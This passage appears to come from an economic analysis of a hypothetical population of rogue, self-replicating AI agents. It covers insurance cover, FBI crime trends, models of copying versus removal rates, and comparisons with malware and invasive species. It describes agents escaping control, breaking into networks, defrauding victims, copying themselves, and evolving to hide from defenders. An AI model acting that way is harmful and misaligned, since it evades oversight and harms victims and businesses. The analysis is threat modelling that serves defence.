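Insured firms seem to do much better. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis found policies adequately covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss. But brokers earn money from selling insurance, and the average is a poor guide to the largest losses. One attack cost the American company UnitedHealth an estimated $2.87 billion, while Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal coverage limit of around $750 million for large companies. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* explains that official figures miss some cover because some large companies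 insure themselves through insurers they own.

A rogue population would hardly strain insurers in an ordinary year, because so few losses are insured. If businesses bore half of the $4.4 billion in annual losses from 100,000 instances and insurers paid 4% of that half, insurers would pay $88 million, or about half a percent of worldwide premiums. A million instances would cost them 5.5% of premiums, slightly more than the rise in the American loss ratio in 2025.

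### What policies exclude

Insurers learned from NotPetya how much cyber risk they had taken on by accident. Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of the insured losses came through property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks, an exposure insurers call "silent cyber". Insurers have since rewritten many policies, but *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from Moody's that this exposure is growing again.

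Cyber policies commonly exclude war, terrorism and hostile acts by states. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, has issued guidance on excluding war and state-backed attacks outside war, because such attacks could spread to many customers at once. Courts may not yet have tested the new wording. Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables. A firm that lost power because a rogue agent had disabled the grid would probably get nothing, even though it could have claimed if the agent had attacked the firm's computers.

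Most cyber policies do not exclude losses involving AI. The reinsurer Munich Re sees no need for broad exclusions yet, but American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Those exclusions mainly apply to harm from a customer's own products or services. A cyber policy that excluded every loss involving AI would be nearly worthless, because human criminals use AI too. The EU's cybersecurity agency found signs of AI in over 80% of phishing emails from late 2024 and early 2025.

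### A claim against nobody

Suppose a rogue agent enters a small manufacturer's network through an old server, rents extra cloud computing at the firm's expense and crashes the ordering system. It also poses as a supplier and persuades an employee to pay a false invoice. The amounts below are invented, and the right-hand column describes typical policies.

| Loss | Amount | What the cyber insurer does |
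|---|---|---|
| Investigation and notices to customers | $40,000 | Pays |
| Sales lost while the system is down | $50,000 | Pays, often after a waiting period |
| Fraudulent cloud charges | $20,000 | Depends on the wording |
| Payment to the false supplier | $60,000 | Pays little or nothing |
| Better security afterwards | $30,000 | Usually does not pay |

The firm would get back $105,000 of its $200,000 loss under a policy with a $10,000 deductible, a $25,000 limit on fraud and no cover for cloud charges. A separate crime policy might cover more of the false invoice.

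Having no operator should not matter for the first two items, because policies usually define an incident by what happened to the customer's systems, such as unauthorised access. But if a crime policy required theft by a "person", the insurer could argue that no person had stolen anything.

The insurer might also suspect that a state was behind the attack and refuse to pay under an exclusion for state-backed attacks. Under some model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, the main test is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located blames another state. Until it does, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, but it has to prove that the exclusion applies. No state directs a rogue agent's attack, so the insurer should have to pay. If the agent ran on a Chinese model such as Qwen, that would be poor evidence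 of Chinese involvement, because anyone can download the model.

Claims are harder to settle when a state launched the agent as a weapon and then lost control of it. A court would have to decide whether the agent was still acting on the state's behalf when it attacked. Even in simpler cases, a dispute over attribution could delay payment for months, and a small firm might not survive the delay.

### Insurers as private regulators

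Insurers often refuse to cover firms that lack basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, software that detects intruders, and reliable backups. These requirements work like regulation, except that a firm can avoid them by going without insurance. They are well suited to defending against rogue agents, because a login check works the same way whether or not anyone could arrest the attacker.

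The evidence that better security reduces claims is encouraging but weak. Currat and colleagues credit better security among insured firms with keeping the number of claims down. At Chubb, claims from large companies fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to about 10 in 2025. But Hinton reports that the average size of these claims doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per 100 policies rose from about $33 million to $44 million. S&P notes that insurers have been withdrawing from customers with poor records, which would reduce claims even if no firm had improved its security.

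Earlier theoretical work was divided on how insurance affects security spending. Biener and colleagues cite one study in which insured firms spent too little and others in which insurance led firms to spend more. Discounts could encourage firms to do more than the minimum, but people in the industry told Currat and colleagues that customers gain little from improving their security beyond a certain level.

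Insurers also care mainly about losses that lead to claims. A rogue agent running on a firm's server may cost the firm so little that it never files a claim, even while the agent uses the server to defraud other people. The insurer then has little reason to pay to find the agent, so private regulation by insurers would do least about the machines that keep a rogue population going.

### Government backstops

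If private insurers can't bear the largest accumulation losses, a government could take them on. Biener and colleagues discuss the government as an insurer of last resort, and Eling and Wirfs (2016) examine pools in which insurers share the risk. In the worked example, a government that paid everything above $100 million would pay $200 million of the shared-flaw loss. If such a loss occurred once in 50 years, a fee of $400 per policy would cover the government's average cost.

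Such a promise could make insurers less careful about covering too many customers who depend on the same software. Charging the fee in advance and making insurers pay the first $100 million would limit this problem. The government would also not cover everyday losses, which make up most of the estimated cost of a rogue population.

Existing schemes may not cover these losses. The American backstop for terrorism covers acts by individuals who are trying to coerce the public or the government. A disaster caused by an agent looking for servers would probably not qualify. A new scheme should therefore define the event by the scale of the damage, regardless of the attacker's identity or motive.

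### Households

Scam losses meet several of Berliner's conditions for insurability better than corporate break-ins do. There are millions of similar households, most losses are modest, and one person's romance scam rarely causes another's. Yet insurance for individuals remains a small part of the cyber market, and most households have no cover for money they send to a scammer.

Scam losses are hard to insure partly because they are hard to prove. An insurer can examine a hacked server, but it can't easily tell whether a customer sent $5,000 to a scammer or to a friend who will give it back. People who feel sure they would never fall for a scam also have little reason to buy a policy, which leaves the insurer with customers at higher risk.

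Nobody knows the right price either. Losses reported to the FBI, including those of businesses, come to about $61 per American. An insurer that paid out 53% of premiums would have to charge about $115 a person to cover them, or about $830 if true losses are closer to $150 billion. A $500 deductible would make policies cheaper and false claims less attractive, but it would also exclude the small scams that are worthwhile for agents with low running costs.

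Where banks must refund scam victims, the duty works like compulsory insurance that customers pay for through fees and lower interest on deposits. It covers even people who would never have bought a policy. Most households have neither a right to a refund nor insurance for scams paid in cryptocurrency, which a rogue agent would prefer.

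## Online crime losses against the size of the digital economy

Banks, shops and insurers can tolerate growing losses from online crime as long as online business grows just as fast. In the United States, losses reported to the FBI rose 19-fold between 2015 and 2025, while online retail sales rose less than fourfold.

### Eleven years of reported losses

The losses below come from the FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The third column adjusts them for inflation with the price index in FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*. For 2015, the calculation is

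$1.1 billion × 322.1 / 237.0 = $1.5 billion

The last column divides losses by online retail sales, which come from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*. For 2025, this gives

$20.877 billion / $1,247.6 billion × 1,000 = $16.73

The ratio needs no adjustment for inflation, because both amounts are in the same year's dollars.

| Year | Reported losses | In 2025 prices | Online retail sales | Losses per $1,000 of sales |
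|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $331 billion | $3.32 |
| 2016 | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $377 billion | $3.98 |
| 2017 | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $436 billion | $3.21 |
| 2018 | $2.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $495 billion | $5.46 |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $554 billion | $6.32 |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | $5.2 billion | $785 billion | $5.35 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $8.2 billion | $916 billion | $7.53 |
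| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $11.3 billion | $972 billion | $10.59 |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $13.2 billion | $1,083 billion | $11.54 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $1,183 billion | $14.03 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $1,248 billion | $16.73 |

Over the decade, online crime losses grew by 34% a year, or 30% after inflation. Online sales grew by 14% a year, so losses per $1,000 of sales grew by 18% a year. CyberScoop reports that losses have risen almost 400% since 2020. The increase is about 300% after inflation and about 210% relative to online sales.

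Online sales are only a rough measure of how much Americans do online. Most of the 2025 losses came from investment scams and other frauds unrelated to shopping, and people outside the United States reported almost $1.6 billion of the total. The $16.73 therefore does not mean that criminals take 1.7% of what people spend in online shops.

A broader measure would give a similar result. *New and Revised Statistics of the U.S. Digital Economy, 2005–2021* (Highfill and Surfield, 2022) puts the value added by the American digital economy at $2.41 trillion in 2021, or 10.3% of GDP. Reported losses that year were $2.86 per $1,000 of value added. The latest estimates on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Digital Economy* page stop at 2022, but the digital economy would have had to triple between 2021 and 2025 for the ratio to stay level. It would then have reached $7.3 trillion, almost a third of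 the American economy of 2021. Losses per internet user would show an even steeper rise, because most Americans were already online in 2015.

### What could distort the series

Reported losses can rise without any extra crime if more victims complain. This probably happened in 2020, when complaints rose by 69% but losses rose by only 20%, according to the FBI's *2020 Internet Crime Report*. The average loss per complaint fell from about $7,500 to $5,300, as we would expect if many people with small losses had started to report them.

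Since 2020, complaints have risen by only 27%, while the average loss has almost quadrupled to $20,699, so nearly all the recent growth comes from larger losses per complaint. People who lose a lot may have become more likely to complain, but that can hardly explain the whole trend. If victims now report one dollar in seven of their losses, they must have reported only one in 35 in 2015 for reporting alone to explain the fivefold rise in the ratio.

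Cryptocurrency prices may also distort the figures, since more than half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency. A boom makes fake investments more tempting and raises the dollar value of coins victims already own. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts the cryptocurrency losses of 2024 at $9.2 billion, so they grew by about 24% in 2025. But all other losses grew by about 29%, from $7.4 billion to $9.5 billion, which a cryptocurrency boom can't explain.

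A few very large cases can distort the losses in a single category. Losses from goods that never arrived or sellers who never got paid rose from $310 million in 2023 to $785 million in 2024, even though complaints fell slightly, and then dropped to $503 million. Large cases distort the total less. In 2020, one company transferred $60 million to a fraudulent account in Hong Kong, all of which it recovered. That transfer equaled 1.4% of the year's reported losses.

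The figures for each category can also change with how cases are classified, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while phishing losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Phishing may have become more lucrative, or analysts may have put different cases in the category. Reclassifying a case doesn't change the total across all categories.

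### Crimes that grew more slowly

The total combines crimes that have grown at very different rates.

| FBI series | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | $54 million | $2.1 billion | 40-fold |
| Losses of people aged 60 and over | $835 million | $7.7 billion | 9-fold |
| All reported losses | $3.5 billion | $20.9 billion | 6-fold |
| Online retail sales, for comparison | $554 billion | $1,248 billion | 2.3-fold |
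| Business email compromise | $1.7 billion | $3.0 billion | 1.8-fold |

Business email compromise, the costliest online crime in 2019, has since grown more slowly than online sales. Ransomware has too, if complaints are a fair guide. Ransomware complaints rose 46% between 2020 and 2025, from 2,474 to 3,611, while online sales rose 59%. Reported ransomware losses are too erratic to show a trend. They fell from $60 million in 2023 to $12 million in 2024, then rose to $32 million. The FBI calls these loss figures artificially low because they usually leave out lost business and some victims report no amount.

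Payment fraud had earlier followed a similar pattern. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reports that it more than doubled, but payments grew slightly faster. In a hypothetical case where fraud grew by 110% and payments by 120%, the fraud rate would fall by about 4.5%. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary of the study on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that intellectual property crimes such as software piracy had declined.

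The pattern may not have lasted. Card and cheque fraud reported to the FBI rose by 63% between 2023 and 2025, four times as fast as online sales. But the 2025 total was only $283 million, and people usually report a stolen card to their bank rather than the FBI, so the FBI's figures are a poor measure of card fraud.

The slower growth of payment fraud is consistent with the refund rules. Banks usually have to refund unauthorized card payments, so they have more reason to block those than payments a victim approved in a fake technical support scam. Business email compromise falls between the two because an employee approves the payment, but the employer bears the loss and can require a second person to check any change of bank details.

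More stolen money also appears to move beyond the banks' reach now, judging by the FBI's efforts to freeze it. In 2019 the bureau's recovery team got back $305 million, or 8.7% of all reported losses. In 2025 the team froze $679 million, only 3.3% of losses, even though by then it also handled transfers abroad.

Incentives probably explain only part of the difference between crimes. Authorised payment scams in Britain fell after banks had to start refunding victims, as incentives would predict, but scams that sent money abroad increased. Some of the difference may come from offenders moving to whatever crime is easiest.

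### Surveys of victims

Surveys don't depend on victims choosing to complain, and they show much less growth. The first official estimates for England and Wales, reported by Silicon UK, were 3.8 million frauds and 2 million cases of computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses, in a year. For the year to March 2025, the ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated 4.2 million frauds and 692,000 cases of computer misuse. Over about nine years, fraud rose by 11% and computer misuse fell by 65%. *Computer misuse incidents fall 21% in latest crime survey data* reports a similar fall in computer misuse, of 61%, between the year to March 2017 and the year to September 2025.

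These surveys count incidents rather than money lost, so they are compatible with the FBI's figures if victims now lose more to each scam. They also cover only individuals and households, so they miss ransomware attacks on companies. Even so, they are good evidence that the typical household does not face several times as much online crime as it did a decade ago.

### Jardine's argument

In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015), Jardine argued that cybercrime statistics are misleading unless they allow for the growth of the internet. A city of 100,000 people with 1,000 violent crimes a year is safer than a town of 1,000 people with 100. He compared more than 30 pairs of raw and adjusted figures from 2008 to 2014, and the adjusted figure was more reassuring in every case.

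His best example is botnets. The number of hijacked computers fell by 80%, from 9.4 million to 1.9 million, and the number per million internet users fell by 89%. Web-based attacks fit his argument less well because they rose 60-fold in total and 32-fold per internet user, although the rate per user had been falling since 2012.

Some of his other adjustments make little sense. He divided the average cost of a data breach by the size of the internet economy. That ratio would fall as the economy grew even if breaches increased tenfold, because the average cost of a breach does not depend on how many there are. He also divided the number of newly discovered flaws in mobile software by the number of mobile subscriptions. But one flaw can affect millions of phones at once, so it is no less dangerous to each owner when more people buy the phone.

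Geer recommended the paper to computer professionals in *For Good Measure*, while The Register pointed to the paper's "relatively poor data" in *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015). Jardine later acknowledged in *Mind the denominator* (2018) that adjusting for size "cannot make bad measures good".

The FBI's figures give Jardine's argument some support for the years when he was writing. Reported losses were about $1 billion in both 2010 and 2015, while online sales doubled, so the ratio of losses to sales roughly halved. It then rose fivefold by 2025. Jardine was right that raw totals exaggerate the trend, but Americans' reported losses have still grown faster than online sales. His conclusion has held up better for computer misuse in England and Wales.

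### Looking for an AI effect

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the figures from 2023 onwards show no large effect of AI on fraud. Losses per $1,000 of online sales grew by 18% a year from 2015 to 2022 and by 16% a year from 2022 to 2025. They grew by 41% in both 2021 and 2022, faster than in any year since.

This is a weak test, because the ratio is so erratic. Its yearly growth from 2016 to 2022 ranged from −19% to 70%, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. If the years are independent, the standard error of the difference between the average growth in those seven years and in the three that followed is

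32 × √(1/7 + 1/3) = 22 percentage points

AI would therefore have had to add about 44 points a year, twice the standard error, to stand out clearly. An effect of 10 points a year would be too small to detect in this series, but it would still be serious because it would add a third to losses within three years.

Individual crimes might reveal more, because AI should help most with scams that depend on writing and conversation.

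| Crime type | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 | Growth, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake job offers | $70 million | $264 million | $363 million | 417% |
| Fake technical support | $925 million | $1,465 million | $2,135 million | 131% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million | 102% |
| Investment fraud | $4,570 million | $6,571 million | $8,649 million | 89% |
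| Romance and confidence scams | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | 42% |
| Business email compromise | $2,947 million | $2,770 million | $3,047 million | 3% |

Losses from romance scams grew more slowly than total losses, which rose 67%, and losses from business email compromise hardly grew at all. If AI were the main cause of the increase, both should have grown faster than the total, although many romance scams that end in a fake investment probably count as investment fraud. The sharp rises in fake job offers and government impersonation fit the AI explanation better. But three years of data are not enough to distinguish the effect of AI from that of better-organised call centres. Even if all the losses that the FBI tagged as involving AI in 2025 had been new that year, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase in total losses.

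The surveys give mixed results too. Fraud in England and Wales rose by 31% in the year to March 2025 after an earlier decline, while computer misuse fell by 32%. Gibbons's *Victimisation levels fall for most Australian cybercrimes* reports that many cybercrimes have become less common since 2023, although almost two thirds of users still experienced at least one in the past year.

Most of these series end before the attacks of autumn 2026. The survey for England and Wales runs to June 2026, and the ONS found no statistically significant change in overall crime against individuals and households. The jump in Japanese data leaks that October is the clearest break in any official series so far, but it is uncertain how much of it AI caused.

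The FBI's total for 2026 should show whether American losses to online crime are still growing faster than online sales. Those sales were 10% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. If they keep growing at that rate, reported losses will have to exceed about $23 billion for the ratio of losses to sales to rise again.

### Offenders that copy themselves

The FBI's series covers a period when criminal groups had to recruit and pay people, or force them to work. Rogue agents could increase their numbers much faster, so extending the 18% growth rate would not predict the losses they would cause. Yearly figures would also reveal a sudden change too late. The FBI published its 2025 totals in April 2026, so the effects of a population that started in January 2025 would have appeared 15 months later.

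Botnets are the closest historical parallel, because some botnet software spreads between machines by itself. In Jardine's figures, the number of hijacked computers fell by four fifths while the number of internet users almost doubled. A growing supply of potential victims is therefore not enough to keep such a population growing. Ordinary botnets rely on a few known weaknesses and central servers, though, and a rogue AI population might not.

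The difference between payment fraud and fake technical support is a better guide to the losses rogue agents would cause, because it depends on who controls the payment rather than who commits the crime. If rogue agents follow the same incentives as human criminals, the losses they cause will grow fastest where victims send cryptocurrency themselves and no institution has to reimburse them.

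## Whether the burden stays level or compounds

The yearly cost estimates assume a fixed number of instances, but a real population could grow or shrink. In the simplest model, the number of instances N changes each day by

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

Here b is the rate at which instances copy themselves when there is plenty of room, and d is the share that defenders remove each day. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available money, victims and vulnerable computers can sustain. Copying slows as N approaches K, because earlier instances have already taken the best servers and the easiest victims. The population levels off when copying and removal balance, at

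N = K(1 − d/b)

The table uses assumed values of 1 million for K and 0.10 a day for b. With these values, a small population would double in about a week if defenders removed nothing, which fits the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices.

| Removal rate per day | Steady population | Average life of an instance | Removals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 200,000 | 12.5 days | 16,000 |
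| 0.09 | 100,000 | 11 days | 9,000 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 10 days or less | 0 in the end |

Raising the removal rate from 8% to 9% a day halves the population, and another small increase eliminates it. A single purge achieves much less. If defenders destroyed 90% of the 200,000 instances and then went back to removing 8% a day, the population would recover to 100,000 in about 110 days and to 180,000 in about 220.

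Small populations may be more fragile than this. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model agents that work together on break-ins, so that larger groups succeed more often. In one example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of their attempts but need to succeed in 20% to replace their losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 2.4%, so groups smaller than about 463 agents fall short of 20% and die out, while larger ones grow.

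These numbers are illustrative, but if such a threshold exists, defenders would not have to find every instance. A purge that removed 99% of 100,000 instances would leave 1,000. That is above the threshold of 463, but the survivors might still die out if they had lost contact with each other. Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources never run short, so their model can't show where growth would stop.

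### Why old malware persists

Many computer viruses persist for a long time on very few machines, which has puzzled epidemiologists. In the model above, this would require each virus to copy itself only slightly faster than it is removed, which is unlikely for so many viruses at once.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* offers an explanation based on the shape of the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the rest had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software that could remove them was usually available within days or weeks.

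They then simulated a network in which most machines have few connections and a few hubs have a great many. Infected machines recover and can catch the virus again. For slowly spreading viruses, the infected share of the network settles at about

2e^(−1/(mλ))

where λ is the rate at which the virus passes along one connection, divided by the rate at which machines recover, and m is half the average number of connections. With an average of six connections, 7% of machines stay infected at λ = 0.10 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. If every machine had exactly six connections, both viruses would die out, because each infected machine would infect fewer than one other before it recovered. Hubs keep the virus going because they catch it often and pass it to many machines.

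The viruses in this data often spread by email or floppy disk, from one contact to the next. An agent that scans the internet can attack machines it has no connection with, so the result may not carry over. Hubs could still matter because many agents would depend on the same hosting companies and model libraries. The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) cites a simulation of a growing network in which protecting 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection. Strict checks at the largest hosts might therefore achieve more than the same effort spread over millions of small ones.

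The best evidence on how fast infections disappear comes from Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a patch, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. Security groups soon took over most of the web addresses the worm contacted for instructions, and the attackers eventually abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used records from these addresses to track infections in 62 countries.

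The Conficker botnet grew until it ran out of vulnerable machines, levelled off around 2010, and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the median country, infections fell 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Infections fell no faster in countries that had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because nobody was using it any more. Ignoring it was probably a mistake, because up to 15% of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus infections, a more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker.

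A decline of 37% a year is about 0.13% a day. At that removal rate, the model's population would level off at 987,000 out of a possible million. The comparison is rough because Conficker was still infecting some machines, so owners must have been cleaning them up faster than the total fell. Even so, ordinary clean-up is far too slow to hold back a population that doubles in a week. A removal rate of 8% a day would have to come mainly from hosts closing accounts, agents running out of money and devices restarting.

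Other malware has survived arrests. Mirai's makers published its source code in 2016 and pleaded guilty the next year, yet Kaspersky's decoys still receive mostly Mirai variants. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents that spread by copying their text files, cites Emotet. In 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

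In both cases, people kept the malware going. Conficker lost its operators and slowly declined. A rogue AI has no operators either, but it might do their work itself, finding new weaknesses and replacing lost servers. If it did this badly, its population would probably shrink as Conficker's did.

### Reasons to expect a level burden

Limits on growth get stronger as a population grows. Agents would compete for the same servers and victims, and might attack each other. The Mirai malware shut rival malware out of the devices it infected. People would also grow warier of strangers as scams became more common.

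Defenders also respond to harm. Suppose the removal rate starts at 0.07 a day and rises by 0.01 for every 100,000 instances, because more victims complain and more companies install patches and filters. With the same K and b as before, the population settles at 150,000. If the carrying capacity doubled to 2 million, the population would rise by only a third, to 200,000, whereas it would double if the removal rate were fixed.

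The same response makes the last instances hard to eliminate. As the harm falls, companies move their staff to other work and governments lose interest, as internet providers may have done with Conficker. This alone could keep a population endemic, even if defenders could remove it.

Better AI models help both defenders and rogue AIs. Companies keep their strongest models private, so defenders can usually use better ones than a rogue AI can run for itself. But an owner who never updates a camera gains little from a better defensive model. The burden would therefore be more likely to stay level for well-run organisations than for people with neglected devices.

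### What could make it compound

The next table changes one part of the model at a time, starting from a population of 200,000.

| Change | Steady population |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Carrying capacity rises by a quarter | 250,000 |
| Copying rate rises by a quarter | 360,000 |
| Removal rate falls by a quarter | 400,000 |
| Defenders remove nothing | 1,000,000 |

Faster copying and better hiding can at most fill the existing capacity, a fivefold increase here. The burden could grow for decades only if capacity kept rising or each instance did more harm.

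**Reinvested income.** An agent that earns more than it spends can pay for another instance. If every instance earned 10% more than its running costs each month and spent the surplus on new copies, the population would triple in a year. But if the new copies pursue the same victims, average income falls until it only covers running costs, and growth stops. Reinvestment therefore gets a population to its limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit much unless the agents find new ways to earn money.

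**Selection.** Some copies will differ, for example because an agent has edited its own instructions. If defenders remove the copies that are easy to spot, the survivors will be better at hiding, and so will their copies. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes AI that people breed for chosen traits from AI that evolves in an open environment, as a rogue population would. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* compares the effect of imperfect controls to that of antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind.

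Selection can act only on differences between agents, and the underlying model limits how useful those differences can be. An agent can rewrite its notes easily, but retraining its model takes far more computing power. Hiding also slows an agent's growth, because an agent that acts less often earns less and copies itself more slowly. Selection might reduce the harm from each instance, since an agent that quietly uses one GPU is likely to last longer than one that runs up a $100,000 bill in a day.

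**Better open-weight models** would raise the copying rate and probably the harm from each instance. AI companies drive the improvement in models, so nothing inside the rogue population would stop it. Larger models need more memory, which protects weak devices for a while, but small models are improving too. The effect on the burden depends on whether defences improve equally fast.

As inference gets cheaper, the same income can support more instances. At $1 an hour per instance, $876 million a year pays for 100,000 instances running continuously, and at 10 cents an hour it would pay for 1 million.

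A tenfold increase in the number of instances need not increase the harm tenfold. If the agents still take only $876 million from the same kinds of crime, the cost to society stays at about $4.4 billion.

Cheaper inference does more harm if it makes new victims worth pursuing. But in the example based on Herley's model, a scammer paying five cents a conversation already catches nearly all the potential victims. A further price cut would add almost no victims, though agents might use the savings to try more kinds of scam or send more messages. The cut would also make it cheaper for defenders to have an AI check every message.

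**More connected devices.** New devices raise the carrying capacity only if they are vulnerable and powerful enough to be useful. Conficker, for example, reached higher peaks in countries where more people used the versions of Windows it could infect. Automatic updates and replacement of old devices would stop the carrying capacity from growing, but cheap devices that stay in use after their makers stop supporting them would keep it growing.

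**Eroding trust.** When people stop dealing with strangers, honest sellers leave too, as in the market for lemons. Scammers also find fewer victims, so the rogue population might shrink even as the burden on society grows. The loss cannot exceed the value of open dealings online, but that value is large. Refunds, guarantees and proof of identity can slow the decline, but they also burden honest users. Of the forces listed here, this one is most likely to raise the burden without population growth.

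### When the burden outgrows the economy

If h is the yearly harm from each instance and Y is the economy's yearly output, the burden as a share of output is

K(1 − d/b) × h / Y

If copying and removal rates stay in proportion, the share rises when

(1 + growth of K) × (1 + growth of h) > 1 + growth of Y

If capacity grew by 12% a year and harm per instance by 7%, the burden would grow by about 20% a year. Suppose it started at 0.1% of output and the economy grew by 3% a year. After 20 years, the burden would be

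0.1% × (1.20 / 1.03)²⁰ = 2.1% of output

| Yearly growth of the burden | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.37% |
| 20% | 0.46% | 2.1% |

The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. If world output is $111 trillion, a starting burden of 0.1% is $111 billion, about 25 times the $4.4 billion estimate for 100,000 instances. A burden that started at $4.4 billion and grew 20% a year for 20 years would reach only 0.08% of output.

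Growth of 20% a year for two decades would multiply the burden by 38. Online crime losses reported to the FBI grew faster than that between 2015 and 2025, so such growth is possible. But it would require new victims, new machines or new kinds of harm every year, and banks and governments would have many chances to respond.

### The comparison with invasive species

The comparison in Perrigo's *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026) suits the nuisance scenario well. Invasive species spread without anyone directing them, and many do steady damage for decades. National Geographic's *Invasive species, explained* describes established invaders as extremely difficult to eradicate, although mass poisoning did clear the rats from Alaska's Hawadax Island. Eradication is easier on an island because few new rats can arrive. The closest equivalent for a rogue AI would be an isolated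 company network.

*High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* (Diagne, Leroy and colleagues, 2021) uses InvaCost, a public database of reported costs, to estimate that invasive species cost at least $1.288 trillion from 1970 to 2017, or $26.8 billion a year on average. It also estimates that the yearly cost could have reached $162.7 billion by 2017, about 0.2% of world output.

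A later study filled gaps in the data by combining the known costs of 162 invasive species with maps of where they live. It put the cost at about $35 billion a year, or $2.2 trillion since 1960, which is 17 times earlier estimates, according to AFP's *Invasive species cost trillions in damages* (2025). The annual figure is eight times the estimate for 100,000 rogue instances. AFP describes the $35 billion as the direct economic cost, while Scimex's *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher* describes it as spending on managing the species, so it is unclear what the figure covers.

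*Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) found that damage from invasive species was higher where economies, populations and farmland were larger. If the same were true over time, the cost would rise with the economy without taking a growing share of it. But damage also lagged by 46 years, so the costs of recent invasions may have hardly begun. A lag that long seems unlikely for software whose copies can double in number in days, though lost trust could take years to show up in economic data.

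The data on invasive species also show how uncertain such totals can be. *Unveiling the hidden economic toll of biological invasions in the European Union* reports costs of $129.9 billion from 1960 to 2020, but only $7.3 billion was both highly reliable and observed. Excluding extreme values cut the average yearly cost in the reliable data from $143.9 million to $8.3 million. *The impacts of biological invasions* adds that costs without a market price, such as the loss of native species, remain underrepresented. Estimates for rogue AI have the same problem, since anxiety and lost openness have no market price either.

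The comparison with weeds fails in several ways. Unlike a weed, an agent could read about the measures planned against it in a security bulletin and change its methods the same day. But people can alter an agent's habitat far faster than they can alter a forest. One software update can protect millions of machines overnight, and a hosting company can switch off a server without harming anything around it.

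Most of the reliable European costs came from damage, and only about 10% from management. For purely computer-based crime, by contrast, Anderson and colleagues found that defence cost more than the crimes themselves. An endemic rogue population could therefore remain expensive even if it did little damage, because people would have to keep defending against it.

### What would make it tolerable

A chronic burden is tolerable if it takes a small, stable share of output, ruins few people, can be reversed, and does not vary too much from year to year. The thresholds are a matter of judgement.

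Even a million instances at an externality ratio of 5 would cost about 0.04% of output. A burden of 2% would be hard to tolerate, since it would be more than four times GovAI's estimate of the cost of all cybercrime today.

How losses are distributed can matter more than their total. If agents took $876 million a year in losses of $100, they would annoy 8.76 million people. If they took it in losses of $100,000, they would hurt only 8,760 people but might ruin many of them. Refunds and insurance could make the second case more tolerable without reducing the total.

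Some of the harm would be easy to reverse. Stolen computing power becomes available again as soon as the agent is gone, and a website can remove a bot test in an afternoon. But if a volunteer project turns newcomers away for five years, there may be nobody left to take it over. Harm that is hard to reverse justifies earlier action than its size in any one year would suggest.

Variability matters because staff, savings and insurance have to cover the bad years. If a population that normally cost $4.4 billion a year also caused a $10 billion accident once a decade, the average annual cost would rise by only $1 billion. But the cost in the accident year would be more than three times the usual amount, and firms that had prepared only for the average could fail.

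### Manageable or escalating

Many people already regard online crime as tolerable. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says that break-ins cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide but are "largely manageable", partly because defenders also find and patch weaknesses. If GovAI's much lower figure of $500 billion is right, society is managing a smaller problem than he thinks. But he was describing today's attacks, and treats the full escape of an AI as a separate case that has not happened yet.

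*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents that spread as text files will resemble computer viruses, which waste money and time and erode trust without threatening civilisation. But it also warns that the agents might be much harder to stop once selection has begun, so it supports removing them early rather than waiting.

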